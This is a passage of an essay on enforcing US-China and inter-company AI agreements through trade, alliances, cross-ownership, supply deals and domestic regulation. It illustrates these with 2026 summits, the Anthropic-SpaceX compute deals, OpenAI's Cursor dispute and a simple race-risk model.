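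Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details in a 10 November speech that also covered tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of American farm goods. He said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

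A warning channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack by the other. But it does not limit how fast either country can develop AI, so there is not yet a limit that trade could help maintain.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim is uncertain because the reports of the Chinese government's account, which promised greater cooperation on AI, give no details, and the White House had not yet released its own. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think Trump gained little from his three summits with Xi that year.

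The trade relationship is also a weak basis for cooperation on anything else. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that China was on track to meet its 2026 soybean pledge but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also cites an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as strains.

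Events unrelated to an AI agreement can add to these strains. Suppose US intelligence suspected that the chief executive of an American chip company was in a relationship with a Chinese spy. The US might tighten its chip controls even without evidence that company secrets had leaked.

The same negotiators now discuss AI and trade at the same summits, but the announced terms do not make tariff cuts depend on how either country behaves in AI. The AI talks may therefore suffer the main drawback of linkage, which is that they could easily collapse if the trade truce does. They may not get its benefit, because a country that raced ahead in AI would not automatically lose its trade terms.

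### Taiwan and military alliances

In Shenzhen, Xi also pressed the United States to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the whole relationship. China claims Taiwan as its territory, which Taiwan's government rejects. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a crisis there could disrupt chip supplies, trade and the AI talks all at once. Linking an AI agreement to Taiwan would therefore carry the same risk as linking it to a trade relationship with a high chance of collapse.

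Military alliances can make agreements among allies easier to enforce. The United States helps to defend Japan and South Korea, so it could make some of that help depend on their restraint in AI. It cannot put the same pressure on China, which does not rely on it for defense.

Other countries can also help to punish a cheat, which *Linkage Politics* calls "player linkage". In the first example, a country that cheated in AI gained 3 and lost 2. If three other countries each made it lose a further 0.5 by reducing their dealings with it, it would lose 3.5 in total, more than it gained, and so would keep its word. But America's allies would probably be slow to punish the United States for breaking a promise to China, and China's partners might be just as slow to punish China. Player linkage should therefore work better within a bloc than between blocs.

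Alliances also create more ways for secrets to leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Rivals that own and supply each other

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, although Google competes with it directly. An investor in a rival loses less if that rival wins, which can make the race safer.

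In the basic model's public race, with an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken. Now suppose the laggard owns a 20% share of whatever the leader wins. If the leader's safety level is *s*, letting the leader win is worth 0.2*s* to the laggard, and overtaking is worth almost *s* − 0.3. The laggard stays behind as long as *s* is no more than 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. In this new calculation from the model, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 62.5%. The leader's expected payoff is still 0.3, because the lower risk makes up for the share that goes to the laggard.

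It matters which company owns the shares. If the leader owns 20% of the laggard, the laggard still gets nothing by letting the leader win, so the risk stays at 70%. Google's stake in Anthropic should therefore reduce the risk more when Anthropic is ahead than when Google is. Even then, a share of the profits would not reassure a rival that mainly feared what the winner would do with its power.

Supplying a rival can also give a company power over it, but Anthropic has spread its business among several suppliers. It plans to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, with suppliers including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Google or Amazon could slow Anthropic down by cutting it off, but would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic.

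Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, but it also supplies computing power to Anthropic. It therefore has less reason than either company to care which of them is first. But it would be unlikely to enforce a slowdown, because it earns more from selling computing power when its customers train larger models.

SpaceX is a more surprising supplier because it owns the developer of Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* explains that demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools had surprised the company.

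The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is around $9.3 billion a quarter, about twice SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If SpaceX ended the deal, it would lose a large source of revenue, and Anthropic would have to replace a large supplier when computing power is scarce.

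This tie looks like it could support other promises, but it may not last. Either company can leave one of the two agreements by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May 2027. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. A company that already plans to leave has little to lose from being cut off, so the tie would no longer deter it from cheating.

A company that rents computers from a rival might also reveal something about its progress, because the owner of a data centre can measure how much power a customer's chips use and may be able to tell when a large training run has started. That could help rivals check whether the company was keeping an agreement to slow down. But the owner would learn nothing about training in other companies' data centres, and the company may not want a competitor to monitor its training at all.

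### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between several companies' AI models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

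OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Cursor could have become another channel for the same kind of copying.

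OpenAI had little leverage over SpaceX. Its models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and customers could still use them through their own OpenAI accounts or Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Cutting off a rival works much better if other suppliers join in, but OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI then changed its mind, extending Cursor's access when the deadline came and announcing a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. OpenAI's models will stay in Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and more developers and businesses will get OpenAI's Astra models. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

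The threat may have won OpenAI those protections, or OpenAI may have had too much to lose by carrying it out. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies have not published the terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Neither company has confirmed these guesses.

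Anthropic had used similar threats before. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the tool. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI after finding that its staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch.

In all these cases a company was protecting its technology or its market, not punishing a rival for neglecting safety. Companies could in principle use the same threat against a reckless competitor, but if several agreed to cut it off together, they would risk another antitrust suit like the one over their alleged slowdown.

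### What a government can enforce

A government can control its own companies by passing laws, inspecting data centres, imposing fines and making government contracts depend on good behaviour. It has much less power over companies in a rival country, so each government has to rely on the other to control the companies in its country.

Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit, and each country has four companies that each have a 10% chance of breaking it in any year. The chance that at least one of the eight breaks it that year is 57%. If the US government polices its companies well enough to cut their chance to 2% each, the overall chance falls only to 39%. If both governments do so, it falls to 15%.

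*Linkage Politics* shows how agreements at home and abroad can support each other. If a breach by an American company would end the agreement with China, the US government has more reason to prevent it, and a company that profits from good relations between the two countries has more reason to comply. But one company's breach could then end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think arms control for AI would fail because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to examine military and economic secrets. The cartel would instead enforce standards that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join because governments might pay more for systems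 that met the standards, help with the cost of compliance and shut others out of valuable markets.

This is a form of linkage, because a company that broke the standards would lose sales. It could reduce the fear of hidden weapons, but it would not slow the development of AI. The members would also need to control markets that a company could not do without.

The November chip rule shows how trade can give a government influence abroad. The United States can influence data centres in Singapore or Brazil because their operators want American chips. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States, a benefit it could later withdraw. It has much less influence over a foreign developer that can get enough chips elsewhere.
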